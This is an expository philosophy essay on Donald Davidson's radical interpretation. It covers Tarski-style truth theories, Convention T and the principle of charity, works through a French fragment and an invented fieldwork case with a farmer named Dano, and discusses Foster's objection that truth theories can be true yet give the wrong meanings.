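# Whether Behaviour Alone Can Fix What a Speaker's Words Mean

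## The radical interpreter and the truth theory

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker's words mean, and what the speaker believes, with no prior knowledge of either. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave the task its name and built much of his account of language around it. His 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation* opens with a man named Kurt saying "Es regnet". A hearer who knows German knows that Kurt has said it is raining. Davidson asked what we could know that would let us interpret Kurt in this way, and how we could come to know it.

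Both are questions about what is possible. Davidson was not describing how children or travellers actually learn a language, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he made no claim about what goes on in an interpreter's head. The difficulty also does not depend on Kurt being foreign. If he had said "It is raining", an English hearer would understand him only by assuming that he speaks her language, and Davidson wanted to know what could support that assumption too.

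### What the interpreter has to go on

Davidson's imagined radical interpreter has only behavioural evidence: what the speaker does and says, and in what circumstances, described without words such as "means" and "believes". She may record that Kurt made certain sounds at noon while rain fell on him, that he nodded when a companion made the same sounds, and that he shook his head at them the next day in sunshine. She may not start by assuming that he was talking about the weather, thought it was raining, or intended to warn someone. Nor may she use dictionaries or bilingual friends, because they would give her knowledge of meaning that someone else has already gained.

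As Gross (2012) explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson restricted the evidence because he hoped to throw light on the concept of meaning and so needed evidence that did not already assume it. An interpreter who learned what "regnet" means from a report of what Kurt meant would have explained nothing. Recordings of Kurt's brain do not mention meaning, but they fall outside the evidence because ordinary speakers understand one another without them, and Davidson held that meaning is public, open to anyone in a position to watch and listen.

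One psychological notion does get in. Davidson let the interpreter know, at an intermediate stage, which sentences Kurt holds true, that is, which ones he accepts as true. Strictly this is a belief, a belief about a sentence, so it goes beyond bare behaviour. Davidson allowed it because an observer can notice it before she knows what the sentence means. A visitor to a Hungarian court can watch a witness swear to a statement, and be fairly sure that the witness holds it true, without understanding a word. That such attitudes can always be read off from cruder facts about behaviour is something that Davidson assumed, as Ludwig (2011) points out in *Donald Davidson*. Granted the assumption, the interpreter's data take this form:

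> Kurt holds true "Es regnet" at time *t* if and only if it is raining near Kurt at *t*.

This is still not a statement of what the words mean. Kurt holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter knows neither. If she knew one, she could work out the other. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be largely consistent and largely right about their surroundings.

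The set-up grew out of a thought experiment by Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960) Quine described radical translation, in which a linguist meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. She notes what prompts the speaker to assent to a sentence or dissent from it, and matches the sentence with one of her own that the same promptings would lead her to accept. In Quine's example, the speaker's sentence "Gavagai" goes with the passing of a rabbit. By promptings Quine meant stimulations of the senses, such as patterns of light striking the eye. His reason was a finding of science itself, that information about the world reaches us only through our sensory receptors. The linguist ends up with a translation manual.

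Davidson changed both the evidence the interpreter uses and the theory she produces. His interpreter relates Kurt's words to the rain itself, an event in surroundings they share, rather than to the stimulation of Kurt's eyes and skin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this as a move from "proximal" to "distal" stimuli. She then uses a sentence of her own to state the conditions in which Kurt's sentence is true, instead of writing a translation manual. A manual pairs sentences with sentences, so a person could learn from one that the German "Es regnet" goes with the Hungarian "Esik az eső" without knowing what either means. The interpreter's result is a claim about German and the weather, which she happens to state in English.

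### Why a theory, and why a theory of truth

A single fact would be enough for the interpreter to understand Kurt's one remark, but German has no longest sentence, so a list with one such fact for every sentence would never end. Davidson observed in the 1960s that each new word or rule of grammar takes a speaker some minimum time to learn, and that nobody suddenly becomes able to grasp the meanings of sentences without any rule. A speaker with a finite mind must therefore form the endless supply of sentences from a finite stock of words and ways of combining them, and the interpreter's knowledge should have the same structure.

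Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, argued against the old and natural idea that we can explain what a sentence means by giving each word an object as its meaning and then combining the objects. Suppose that in "Theaetetus flies" the name means the man Theaetetus and the verb means the property of flying. A list of these two items is not a claim that anyone flies, and adding a relation to join them only gives a list of three. A rule can explain how words combine without such objects. In Ludwig's French version of another of Davidson's examples, the rule is that "la mère de" followed by any term refers to the mother of whatever that term refers to. This settles the reference of "la mère de Jean", "la mère de la mère de Jean" and every longer phrase built the same way, without assigning an object to "la mère de" itself.

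Davidson wanted rules that would do the same for whole sentences. The obvious target is a finite theory that implies, for every sentence *s*, a statement of the form "*s* means that *p*". In most places a logician can replace one expression with another that applies to the same things, but after "means that" only a synonym is safe, so the theory would first need an account of synonymy. Davidson's solution was to replace "means that" with "is true if and only if", whose logic is well understood. The new statements still pair a sentence described on the left with a sentence used on the right that gives its meaning, and this pairing is what matters.

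The object language is the language being interpreted, and the metalanguage is the language in which the interpreter writes her theory. A T-sentence is a metalanguage statement of the form "sentence *s* is true if and only if *p*". A truth theory for a language is a finite set of axioms about words and how they combine that implies, for each sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true.

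### A truth theory for a scrap of French

Ludwig gives a small example, with French as the object language and English as the metalanguage. The vocabulary is two names ("Marie", "Jean"), a verb that needs one name ("dort"), a verb that needs two ("aime"), a phrase for "not" and a word for "and". Six axioms cover it:

1. "Marie" refers to Mary.
2. "Jean" refers to John.
3. For any name *n*, *n* followed by "dort" is true if and only if what *n* refers to is sleeping.
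4. For any names *n* and *m*, *n* followed by "aime" followed by *m* is true if and only if what *n* refers to loves what *m* refers to.
5. For any sentence *A*, "ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by *A* is true if and only if it is not the case that *A* is true.
6. For any sentences *A* and *B*, *A* followed by "et" followed by *B* is true if and only if *A* is true and *B* is true.

The names and verbs alone yield six sentences, two with "dort" and four with "aime". Axioms 5 and 6 can be applied again to the sentences they produce, so the number of sentences is unlimited. The sentence "Marie dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" uses every axiom. The axioms yield its T-sentence as follows.

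- (a) By axiom 6, the whole sentence is true if and only if "Marie dort" is true and "ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true.
- (b) By axiom 3, "Marie dort" is true if and only if what "Marie" refers to is sleeping.
- (c) By axiom 1, what "Marie" refers to is Mary. So "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping.
- (d) By axiom 5, "ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if it is not the case that "Jean aime Marie" is true.
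- (e) By axiom 4, "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if what "Jean" refers to loves what "Marie" refers to.
- (f) By axioms 1 and 2, "Jean aime Marie" is therefore true if and only if John loves Mary.
- (g) Putting (c), (d) and (f) into (a): "Marie dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping and it is not the case that John loves Mary.

A proof like this, which uses only the axioms for the sentence's parts and the rules for combining them, is called a canonical derivation. Without this restriction, someone could use ordinary logic to add "and either Mary is sleeping or she is not" to the right-hand side of (g). The longer statement would still be true, but nobody would offer its right-hand side as a translation of the French.

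The order of the steps matters too. "Ce n'est pas le cas que Marie dort et Jean aime Marie" has two possible structures. If the negation covers everything after it, the sentence means that Mary is not both asleep and loved by John. If it covers only "Marie dort", the sentence means that Mary is not asleep and that John loves her. If Mary is asleep and John does not love her, the sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second. So the left-hand side of a T-sentence has to identify the French sentence by how its parts fit together, not merely as a string of words. Logicians call this a structural description.

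Each of the six axioms matches a French expression with an English one that translates it. A truth theory with this feature is interpretive, and so are the T-sentences that follow from it by canonical derivation. Someone who knows that the theory is interpretive can infer from (g) that the French sentence means that Mary is sleeping and it is not the case that John loves Mary. The theory itself does not use the phrase "means that", which returns only in this last step.

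Real languages need a more complex theory. "Es regnet" is true on some occasions and false on others, so its T-sentence has to mention the speaker and the time: "Es regnet", when a speaker *x* utters it at a time *t*, is true if and only if rain is falling near *x* then. Words like "every" and "some" require the notion of satisfaction, which relates objects to incomplete sentences. Snow satisfies "*x* is white", for example, but coal does not. Ludwig holds that the ideas in the six-axiom theory carry over to these cases without much change. Adverbs, commands and reports of what people said or thought are harder, and Davidson spent a good part of his career trying to fit them into a truth theory.

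### Convention T

Davidson took the form of these theories from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had a different aim. Tarski wanted to define the word "true" for a given language, and he needed a test for whether a definition had succeeded. In the version that Tarski (1944) gave in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, the definition must imply every sentence of the form "*X* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is a sentence of the language and *X* is a name of that sentence. His example was:

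> The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

The statement that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white looks less trivial as a test once one sees that the left-hand side only names the sentence, while the right-hand side uses it. Tarski pointed out that quotation marks are just one way to name a sentence; one could instead list its letters by their positions in the alphabet, beginning with the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd. The result would not look trivial, and neither does the statement that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining, unless the reader already knows German.

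When the object language is not part of the metalanguage, the right-hand side of a T-sentence must contain a translation of the object-language sentence instead of the sentence itself. Convention T, the general test of a truth theory's adequacy, therefore requires the theory to imply, for every sentence of the object language, a T-sentence whose right-hand side translates that sentence.

Tarski wanted to define truth, so he could take translation, and with it sameness of meaning, for granted. He worked with formal languages, like those of symbolic logic, in which the rules for forming sentences are exact, and he thought that truth could be defined only approximately for spoken languages. Davidson wanted to explain meaning, and he proposed to do so by treating truth as already understood. He could not start from translation, because that would have assumed the notion he was trying to explain.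 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes his later admission that this difference from Tarski "only gradually dawned on me".

Tarski's Convention T assumed the notion of translation, requiring the right-hand side of a T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left. By 1973 Davidson had rewritten it to require only that the right-hand side be true if and only if the sentence on the left is true. An interpreter then has to check only whether her T-sentences are true, and Davidson thought evidence about what speakers hold true would be enough for that. Taken one sentence at a time, the new standard is very weak, since any true sentence can be paired with any other. Davidson therefore relied on the theory as a whole. If a finite set of axioms gave T-sentences that together best fit everything speakers hold true, in all the circumstances in which they hold it true,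 he hoped the right-hand sides would turn out to be translations.

### Two projects, and two readings of the question

The French example explains how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words, but not what makes the words mean what they do. The derivation shows what each word contributes to the truth conditions of the whole sentence. Axiom 4 has "loves" on the English side, but the theory does not include the facts about French speakers that make "loves" right there and "envies" wrong. Davidson acknowledged this in 1967, when he wrote of his own small theory of reference that giving the meanings of the simplest parts was "not in the bargain". Radical interpretation is meant to explain what gives the words their meanings, by working out what evidence about speakers could show that one set of axioms is right.

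Ludwig treats the projects as parts of a single enterprise, but thinks Davidson's early writing conflated them. In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson moved from asking how sentences depend on words to asking what could guarantee a correct theory, without signalling that he had changed the subject. Some readers concluded that he was reducing meaning to truth conditions, and others that he had given up on meaning and was offering something more tractable. Ludwig rejects both readings. He thinks Davidson was still trying to explain meaning, and was looking for a test that made no mention of meaning and that only interpretive truth theories would pass.

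The question whether behaviour alone can fix what a speaker's words mean can be read in two ways. It may be about whether an interpreter can find out the meaning from behaviour, or about whether behaviour makes the meaning what it is. A yes to either does not imply a yes to the other. Behaviour might be good evidence of meaning without making it what it is, just as tree rings let a forester find out an oak's age without making the oak that old. Conversely, everything Kurt does and would do might settle what he means even though no interpreter could ever learn all of it.

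Davidson answered yes on both readings. According to Gross, he held that the evidence available to a radical interpreter both determines all the facts about meaning and allows someone to discover them. The reasoning goes back to Quine. People learn language from one another and use it to communicate, so the participants in a conversation should in principle be able to discover everything about meaning. Interpretivism is the general name for such views, on which having a belief, desire or meaning consists in being correctly interpretable as having it.

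The readings differ when two truth theories fit all the evidence equally well. If behaviour is only evidence of meaning, the choice between them is underdetermined, since one theory may be correct and the other mistaken even though the interpreter cannot tell which. But if behaviour makes meaning what it is, there is no further fact that could make only one of them correct. Davidson accepted that this indeterminacy would sometimes occur.

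On Davidson's position, Kurt can know directly what he means, without watching his own behaviour in the rain, provided that what he knows could never conflict with the verdict of an interpreter who had all the evidence. Gross separates the claim that behavioural evidence is enough to recover all the facts about meaning from the claim that anyone who says what a speaker means must rely on such evidence. Davidson needs only the first claim.

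The claim that the evidence exhausts the facts is harder to establish. In a 2005 book on Davidson that Gross discusses, Ludwig and Ernest Lepore could not reconstruct a persuasive argument for it, though they allowed that there may be no argument on so basic a matter that would move an opponent. If so, the claim has to be judged largely by its consequences. If two theories fit everything Kurt does, but one of them plainly gets his meaning wrong, that would count heavily against the claim.

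## Davidson's argument that a testable truth theory gives meanings

An interpreter can check whether a truth theory fits what speakers accept and reject without knowing what any of their words mean. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson claimed that if a theory's T-sentences, taken together, "optimally fit the evidence about sentences held true by native speakers", then their right-hand sides give the meanings of the sentences on the left.

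Davidson developed the idea in two more papers. *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) compared the interpreter with someone watching a gambler. Whether the gambler takes a bet depends on how likely he thinks he is to win and how much he wants the prize, but the onlooker sees only whether he takes it. *Thought and Talk* (1975) treated interpretation as part of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

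### From observations to a theory

The interpreter begins by noting which sentences Kurt holds true and what is happening around him. She might note that he holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. If many such observations of Kurt and his neighbours agree, she generalises that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near them then. Davidson counted a generalisation like this as evidence for the matching T-sentence, on which "Es regnet" is true when spoken by a German speaker at a time if and only if it is raining near the speaker then.

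This last step replaces "hold true" with "is true", as Eelink points out in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic* (2014), and no number of observations justifies that by itself. Kurt would accept "Es regnet" in the rain if it meant that it was raining and he was right about the weather, but also if it meant that the sun was shining and he was always wrong. In *Thought and Talk* Davidson looked for "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied" (quoted by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*), and charity is that method. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about the weather, which rules out the second possibility. She then learns both that the sentence is true when it is raining and that Kurt, when he accepts it, believes that it is raining. The T-sentence stays provisional because he may sometimes be mistaken.

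The interpreter takes the sentences in a set order. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson’s Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, quotes Davidson's sequence, which starts with logical form, moves to sentences whose truth depends on the time and place of speaking, and ends with everything else. Logic can come first because logical words leave a pattern in what a speaker accepts, whatever the sentences are about. If adding a particle to a sentence always turns acceptance into rejection and rejection into acceptance, the particle works like "not". If the speaker accepts two sentences joined by some word exactly when he accepts each of them alone, that word works like "and". Words such as "bachelor" come later because the interpreter can't tell from the passing scene whether they apply. She must first be able to see what the speaker treats as evidence for applying them.

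With some provisional T-sentences in hand, she looks for axioms that imply them. She never observes what a single word contributes to a sentence, so each axiom is a hypothesis supported only by the success of the T-sentences that follow from it. The axioms also imply T-sentences for sentences she has not yet heard, which gives her predictions. When a prediction fails, she either changes an axiom or decides that the speaker got something wrong. Changing the axiom for a word alters the T-sentence of every sentence that contains it, so a change that corrects one T-sentence can make another false.

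The phrase "speakers of German" raises a difficulty. To know that Kurt and his neighbours share a language, the interpreter must know that they mean the same by the same sounds, and can find that out only by interpreting them. Eelink gives this as one reason Davidson later took a single person's speech as the basic case.

### A case with forty observations

Suppose an interpreter meets Dano, a farmer who keeps a dog and a horse and whose language no outsider has learned. She has picked out four short sentences in his speech, apparently built from four words: "Miro pel", "Miro dun", "Seta pel" and "Seta dun". She says each sentence to him in a questioning tone on ten occasions, and he nods or shakes his head. She takes a nod to show that he holds the sentence true and a shake to show that he holds it false. She also writes down what the animals are doing.

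Her first theory has four axioms. "Miro" refers to the dog, and "Seta" refers to the horse. A name followed by "pel" is true if and only if the animal it refers to is lying down. A name followed by "dun" is true if and only if that animal is eating. The results are as follows.

| Sentence | Condition in the theory | Condition held: nod | Condition held: shake | Condition did not hold: nod | Condition did not hold: shake |
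| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miro pel | the dog is lying down | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Miro dun | the dog is eating | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Seta pel | the horse is lying down | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Seta dun | the horse is eating | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Thirty-eight of the forty responses fit the theory. In each of the other two, either Dano made a mistake or the theory is wrong.

One of them concerns the dog. Miro was lying awake in the yard, two steps from Dano in full daylight, when Dano shook his head at "Miro pel". To keep her axiom, the interpreter would have to suppose that Dano could not tell the dog was lying down. She can think of no reason for such a mistake, so she suspects the theory. According to her notes, the dog was asleep the other five times it was lying down, and the horse was asleep all three times it was. Both animals were awake whenever they were on their feet. If "pel" is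 true of an animal when it is asleep, all twenty responses to the "pel" sentences fit.

They would fit equally well if "pel" applied only to animals that are both asleep and lying down. But horses often doze on their feet, so she can test this. Dano should accept "Seta pel" of a horse dozing upright if "pel" means "is asleep", but reject it if "pel" also requires lying down. She waits until she sees a horse dozing upright, then asks him, and he nods.

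The other misfit came one evening when the horse stood across the yard with its head in a bucket. Dano nodded at "Seta dun", but the bucket was empty. A mistake is easy to explain here, since anyone standing where Dano stood would have thought the horse was eating. Changing the axiom would also remove the misfit. If "dun" applies to any animal with its mouth in its food or its food container, Dano was right on all twenty occasions. To test this, she walked him over to the bucket and asked again while the horse still had its head inside. He looked in and shook his head. Under the changed axiom he should have nodded, so she kept "is eating" and treated the earlier nod as a mistake.

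Her revised theory fits 39 of the 40 responses and treats the other as Dano's mistake. She could fit all 40 by adding an exception to the axiom for "dun" that covers that horse on that evening, but then she would need a new exception after every surprise. She wants a simple theory on which his errors make as much sense as his successes, not a perfect score, and in this case she learned more from two well-chosen further questions than from the original count.

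The axioms also let her make predictions about sentences beyond the four. If she learns from Dano's responses to "Kavi pel" that "Kavi" refers to the cat, she can predict when he will accept "Kavi dun" before anyone has said it. She could not have made that prediction from four T-sentences learned separately.

Sometimes further questions can't settle what a speaker means. Suppose Dano uses one word for rabbits and for hares, even at close range. He may think that hares are rabbits, or his word may cover both. Davidson held that there is no fact about which account is right if an interpreter can make everything else Dano says and does fit either one, by adjusting what she takes him to believe or mean elsewhere.

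### How charitable the interpreter should be

The interpreter assumed that Dano's responses were consistent with one another and that he saw roughly what she would see. Davidson later named these two assumptions. Coherence is the assumption that the speaker's thought has a degree of logical consistency. Correspondence is the assumption that the speaker responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in similar circumstances.

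She could not identify logical words without assuming coherence. Suppose she thinks that the particle "ob" means "not", but Dano regularly accepts "Miro dun" and "Miro dun ob" at the same moment. She should give up her reading of "ob" before she concludes that he regularly contradicts himself. Eelink concludes that, for Davidson, nobody could discover a speaker with a fundamentally different logic, because an interpreter can recognise a word for "every" or "not" only by finding her own logic in its use. A speaker can still be muddled on particular points. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, extend coherence to action by requiring that the speaker's beliefs and desires also make reasonable sense of his choices.

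Correspondence is harder to state well. In 1973 Davidson told interpreters to make speakers "right when plausibly possible", and he sometimes spoke of maximising agreement between speaker and interpreter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second formula misleading, because an interpreter should attribute a false belief whenever what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable. Richard Grandy had argued this in 1973 with an example. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only person with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter trying to make Paul's remark true would take it to be about the man in the garden. But the remark is plainly about the man drinking water, so it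 is false.

Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. The interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that are connected to one another and to the world as her own are, and should include the mistakes she would have made in the speaker's place. She would have mistaken the water for a martini, so she attributes that mistake to Paul. The same reasoning excused Dano's nod about the bucket. Lepore and Ludwig see Davidson's later principle of correspondence as a move towards Grandy's, because it allows for the speaker's history and point of view. Davidson's principle is also meant to identify which of an utterance's many causes the speaker is talking about, and a later section examines whether it can.

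The principle of humanity gives better results than a simple rule of agreement, but the interpreter can apply it only as far as she knows the speaker's situation. She can see where Dano was standing, but to find out what his grandmother told him about thunder, she would already need to understand a good deal of his language. Early on, then, she has little choice but to assume that he is right about what is in front of him. She can make subtler allowances as her theory grows.

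A more serious worry is that charity hides real error. If an interpreter always looks for a reading on which people are right, whole communities with false beliefs may come out as speaking the truth about something else. People who blamed fevers on bad air might turn out to have been talking about mosquitoes. Davidson replied in *Thought and Talk* that people can be wrong about a thing only if they are right about much else about it, because otherwise nothing makes it the thing they are wrong about. He asked how sure we are that some of the ancients believed the earth was flat. Our earth is one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a hot star, and someone who believed none of this might not be thinking about the earth at all.

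The example strains Davidson's reply, but his main point survives, which is that some true beliefs have to be in place before a false one can be about anything in particular. Most readers will say that the ancients were thinking about the earth, since they stood on it, ploughed it and sailed round parts of it. Davidson can count their beliefs about doing these things among the true ones that gave them their subject. He did not say how many true beliefs are needed, or which ones, and nobody has a way of counting beliefs that would settle the question. The reply also leaves any single belief open to doubt, so charity does not require an interpreter to credit the bad-air theorists with knowing that insects spread the disease, and they can be read as right about swamps, summer and shivering but wrong about the cause.

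Davidson regarded charity as compulsory. According to Lepore and Ludwig, he held that interpretation must be possible, that this alone justifies whatever principles it requires, and that the alternative is to find the speaker unintelligible. They add that the interpreter must assume not only that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings, but also that he knows what he thinks and what his sentences mean. Otherwise she could learn nothing about his thoughts or his meanings from his acceptance of a sentence. Davidson concluded that to be a speaker at all is to be mostly right about all three.

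An interpreter must treat speakers as mostly right, but this does not show that they are mostly right unless every speaker can be interpreted. Similarly, a detective has to work as though every crime leaves traces, because she can solve only those that do, but some crimes may leave none. Charity therefore rests on the premise that meaning is public, so it cannot be used to support that premise. The philosopher Martin Stokhof, in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, grants that people have qualms about an argument from what interpretation requires, but he asks whether theories that do without such an argument are still about the same phenomenon. He compares them to rival schools of ethics, which may be concerned with different notions of the good. His question is a fair one to put to a critic, but it does not show that every speaker can be interpreted.

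### Whether holding true can be spotted first

All of this assumes that the interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker holds true before knowing what they mean. Holding a sentence true is useful as evidence because it does not depend on the speaker's purposes. Kurt may say "Es regnet" to get someone to shut a window or to excuse himself from a walk, but the sentence means the same each time.

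Even so, the interpreter must still infer an attitude from the recorded nod. Bennett objected that Davidson treated the complicated business of intending to express a truth as a single thing and did not examine it. He thought it implausible that someone who understood none of a speaker's sentences could tell whether the speaker thought one of them true, plausible, probable or merely desirable. Davidson later took a speaker's preferences between sentences as the evidence, which allowed for degrees of belief and desire from the start.

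In Dano's case the interpreter can rule out some of these alternatives. If his nods expressed wishes, they would not stop each time the horse stopped eating, unless his wishes happened to change at the same times. But this argument relies on her guess that "Seta dun" is about the horse's eating. She has to support her views of the attitude and the meaning together, by how well they fit everything else.

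Her reading of the gestures raises the same problem. Bulgarians traditionally shake their heads for yes, and Dano may do so too. If she swaps yes and no in all her entries, she gets a mirror image of her revised theory. "Miro pel" is now true if and only if the dog is not asleep, and "Seta dun" is true if and only if the horse is not eating. The word she had read as "and" now means "or", because Dano now rejects the joined sentence exactly when he rejects both of its parts. The particle for "not" keeps its meaning. The mirror theory fits 39 of the 40 responses, as the revised theory does, and makes Dano equally consistent and well informed, so she cannot use charity to choose between them.

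Dano's behaviour outside the questioning can show whether he is reversing his answers. He sometimes says "Seta dun" unprompted, pointing at a horse with its mouth full of hay, and people mostly volunteer sentences that they accept. Using this as evidence requires the interpreter to assume that Dano is mostly sincere. A lone liar among honest neighbours would be easy to catch, since his words would not match theirs. If Dano reversed everything all his life, and nothing he did ever revealed it, Davidson's premises would imply that he was not lying and that his words meant the opposite of what he pretended.

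Questions and commands pose a further problem, because nobody holds them true. Davidson suggested that they still reveal what a speaker holds true or false. For example, someone who orders a door shut presumably holds the sentence "The door is shut" false. Eelink objects that the interpreter can infer this only if she knows which statement corresponds to which command, which requires some understanding of grammar. But on Davidson's account she learns the grammar from what speakers hold true, so the account is circular. Eelink suggests that she might start with simple remarks about the surroundings and work out the grammar as she interprets them.

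The claim that a speaker holds a sentence true is probably best understood as one more hypothesis, not as a fact the interpreter collects before she starts theorising. The same behaviour has to support it along with her hypotheses about belief and meaning. Davidson can accept this, since he wanted evidence that did not assume what particular sentences mean, and nods, gestures and pointing qualify. But the interpreter then has to work out three things instead of two (what the speaker holds true, believes and means), with no more evidence than before.

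### The argument and its premises

Davidson never set out his argument in numbered lines, but it comes to something like this:

1. Meaning is public: other people can in principle find out whatever a speaker means.
2. What no behaviour could reveal is no part of what the speaker means.
3. Therefore a truth theory that fits all of a speaker's behaviour, under charity and the demand for a finite structure, captures what the speaker means.

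Premise 1 is appealing because, as Quine pointed out, people learn words from one another. A child learns "rain" from adults whose thoughts she cannot inspect, and it would be strange if she learned something they had no means of showing her. Eelink shows that Davidson started from the view that meaning is public and then tried to show that interpretation is possible from the evidence he allowed. He did not argue, as some readers suppose, from the success of linguists who have learned unknown languages in the field. He later described his argument as "an informal proof" that this evidence and his constraints are enough, and he granted that real linguists may use other evidence.

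Premise 2 is stronger. Someone could agree that others can always find out what a speaker means, and still think that a brain scan or a record of the speaker's childhood might be part of how they do it. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning is "all there is to learn". He held that meanings depend on behaviour, so an interpreter may ascribe one only so far as it helps to explain what the speaker does, but he did not think that talk of meaning could be translated into talk of behaviour. To see the premise's appeal, suppose that Dano's word "dun" secretly meant something other than eating, and that nothing he said or did, or would say or do under any questioning, ever differed as a result. It is hard to say what the secret meaning would amount to, or how he could have picked it up from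 his parents. The section on the causes of utterances covers whether every hidden difference is as inconsequential as this one.

The "therefore" in line 3 needs further support. Even if all the facts about meaning lie in behaviour, a truth theory might fit the behaviour and still miss some of them. Davidson relied here on the size and structure of the task, and Bennett illustrates well why this seems promising. The sentence "It rains somewhere at some time" is true wherever and whenever anyone says it, so a T-sentence that gave its condition as diamonds being harder than glass would also be true. But "It is raining here now" is true at some places and times and false at others, and it is very hard to find a condition that matches it at all of them and has nothing to do with rain. Once the interpreter has worked out the word for rain from sentences of this second kind, she can use the result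 to interpret the first kind, because the same axiom has to serve in both. Bennett thinks Davidson was right to expect meaning to emerge from a theory of the whole language, but complains that he never properly explained why it should.

It is also unclear how much Davidson required for optimal fit. Eelink distinguishes two readings. On the weaker, a theory fits optimally if all its T-sentences are true. On the stronger, the T-sentences must meet further conditions, two of which Davidson gave in footnotes he added in 1982. First, the T-sentences must be lawlike, meaning they hold in unobserved and merely possible cases as well as observed ones. Second, for a sentence such as "That is snow", the evidence must rest on a causal link between the presence of snow and the speaker's assent.

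Ludwig finds a puzzle in the way Davidson put the claim. Davidson had asked what we could know that would let us interpret a speaker, and how we could come to know it. If what we need to know is that a radical interpreter has confirmed a certain theory, then the answer to the second question would explain how to check that an interpreter had confirmed it. But that answer was supposed to explain how to be a radical interpreter. Ludwig proposes to make an interpretive truth theory the goal and ask whether the evidence and the constraints are enough to reach it. A single theory that met every constraint but gave the wrong meanings would refute this version of the claim, and in 1976 the British philosopher John Foster argued that such theories are easy to construct.

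## True theories that give the wrong meanings

Davidson had considered a case of this kind nine years before Foster wrote. In *Truth and Meaning* he imagined a theory for English that implied this T-sentence:

> "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

The T-sentence "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, because snow is white and grass is green, but nobody would offer it as an account of what "Snow is white" means. Davidson granted that it was grotesque, but he did not think this counted against a theory that implied it, provided the theory also gave correct results for every other sentence, based on that sentence's words and their arrangement. He doubted that any theory that implied it could do this, but wrote that if one did, there would not be "anything essential to the idea of meaning that remained to be captured".

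### Why snow and grass fail the test

A truth theory has to derive the T-sentence for "Snow is white" from axioms for "snow" and "is white", and those words also appear in other sentences. As Soames (1992) explains in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding*, the obvious way to derive "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is to let "snow" refer to grass and "is white" apply to green things. But then "Snow is grass" is true if and only if grass is grass, so the theory counts a falsehood as true.

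Sentences with words like "that" make the test much harder to pass. "That book was stolen" is true for a speaker at a time if and only if the book the speaker points out at that time was stolen earlier. An interpreter can similarly test "That is white" on a bedsheet, an egg and a lawn. If her axiom applies "is white" to green things, she will expect speakers to accept "That is white" of the lawn, and they won't. Speakers can point at almost anything, so an acceptable axiom has to separate the white things from all the others. Davidson called such sentences "a very sensitive test" of a theory. In a note added in 1982, he complained that critics had overlooked this. He wrote that no reasonably simple theory could imply the snow-and-grass T-sentence and also give the right conditions for "That is snow" and "This is white".

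### Adding a clause that is always true

The test with "that" shows at most that a predicate applies to the right objects, so Foster's theories pass it. Ian Rumfitt, in *Les neiges d'antan sont encore blanches*, a review of Davidson's 1970 lectures, explains the method using "is white", although Foster's own example was "is a part of". Under the altered axiom, "is white" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is white and the earth moves. Since the earth moves, the predicate still applies to exactly the white things. Brian Loar raised a similar objection in the same 1976 collection.

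The six-axiom theory of French from the first section shows how far the change spreads. Suppose that someone leaves five axioms alone and replaces axiom 3 with this:

> 3*. For any name *n*, *n* followed by "dort" is true if and only if what *n* refers to is sleeping and the earth moves.

The derivation of the T-sentence for "Jean dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Marie dort" uses the altered axiom twice, once inside a negation. It goes as follows.

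- (a) By axiom 6, the whole sentence is true if and only if "Jean dort" is true and "ce n'est pas le cas que Marie dort" is true.
- (b) By axioms 2 and 3*, "Jean dort" is true if and only if John is sleeping and the earth moves.
- (c) By axiom 5, "ce n'est pas le cas que Marie dort" is true if and only if it is not the case that "Marie dort" is true.
- (d) By axioms 1 and 3*, "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping and the earth moves.
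- (e) Putting (b), (c) and (d) into (a): the whole sentence is true if and only if John is sleeping and the earth moves, and it is not the case both that Mary is sleeping and that the earth moves.

The two theories agree about the negation. If Mary is awake, "Mary is sleeping and the earth moves" is false, so its negation is true, as it should be. If she is asleep, the negation is false. Adding a true clause to a sentence with "and" never changes whether the sentence is true, and whether a sentence built with "not" or "and" is true depends only on whether its parts are true. So the two theories agree about every sentence of the fragment, however long. They would also agree about "Cela dort" ("That is sleeping"), whatever the speaker pointed at.

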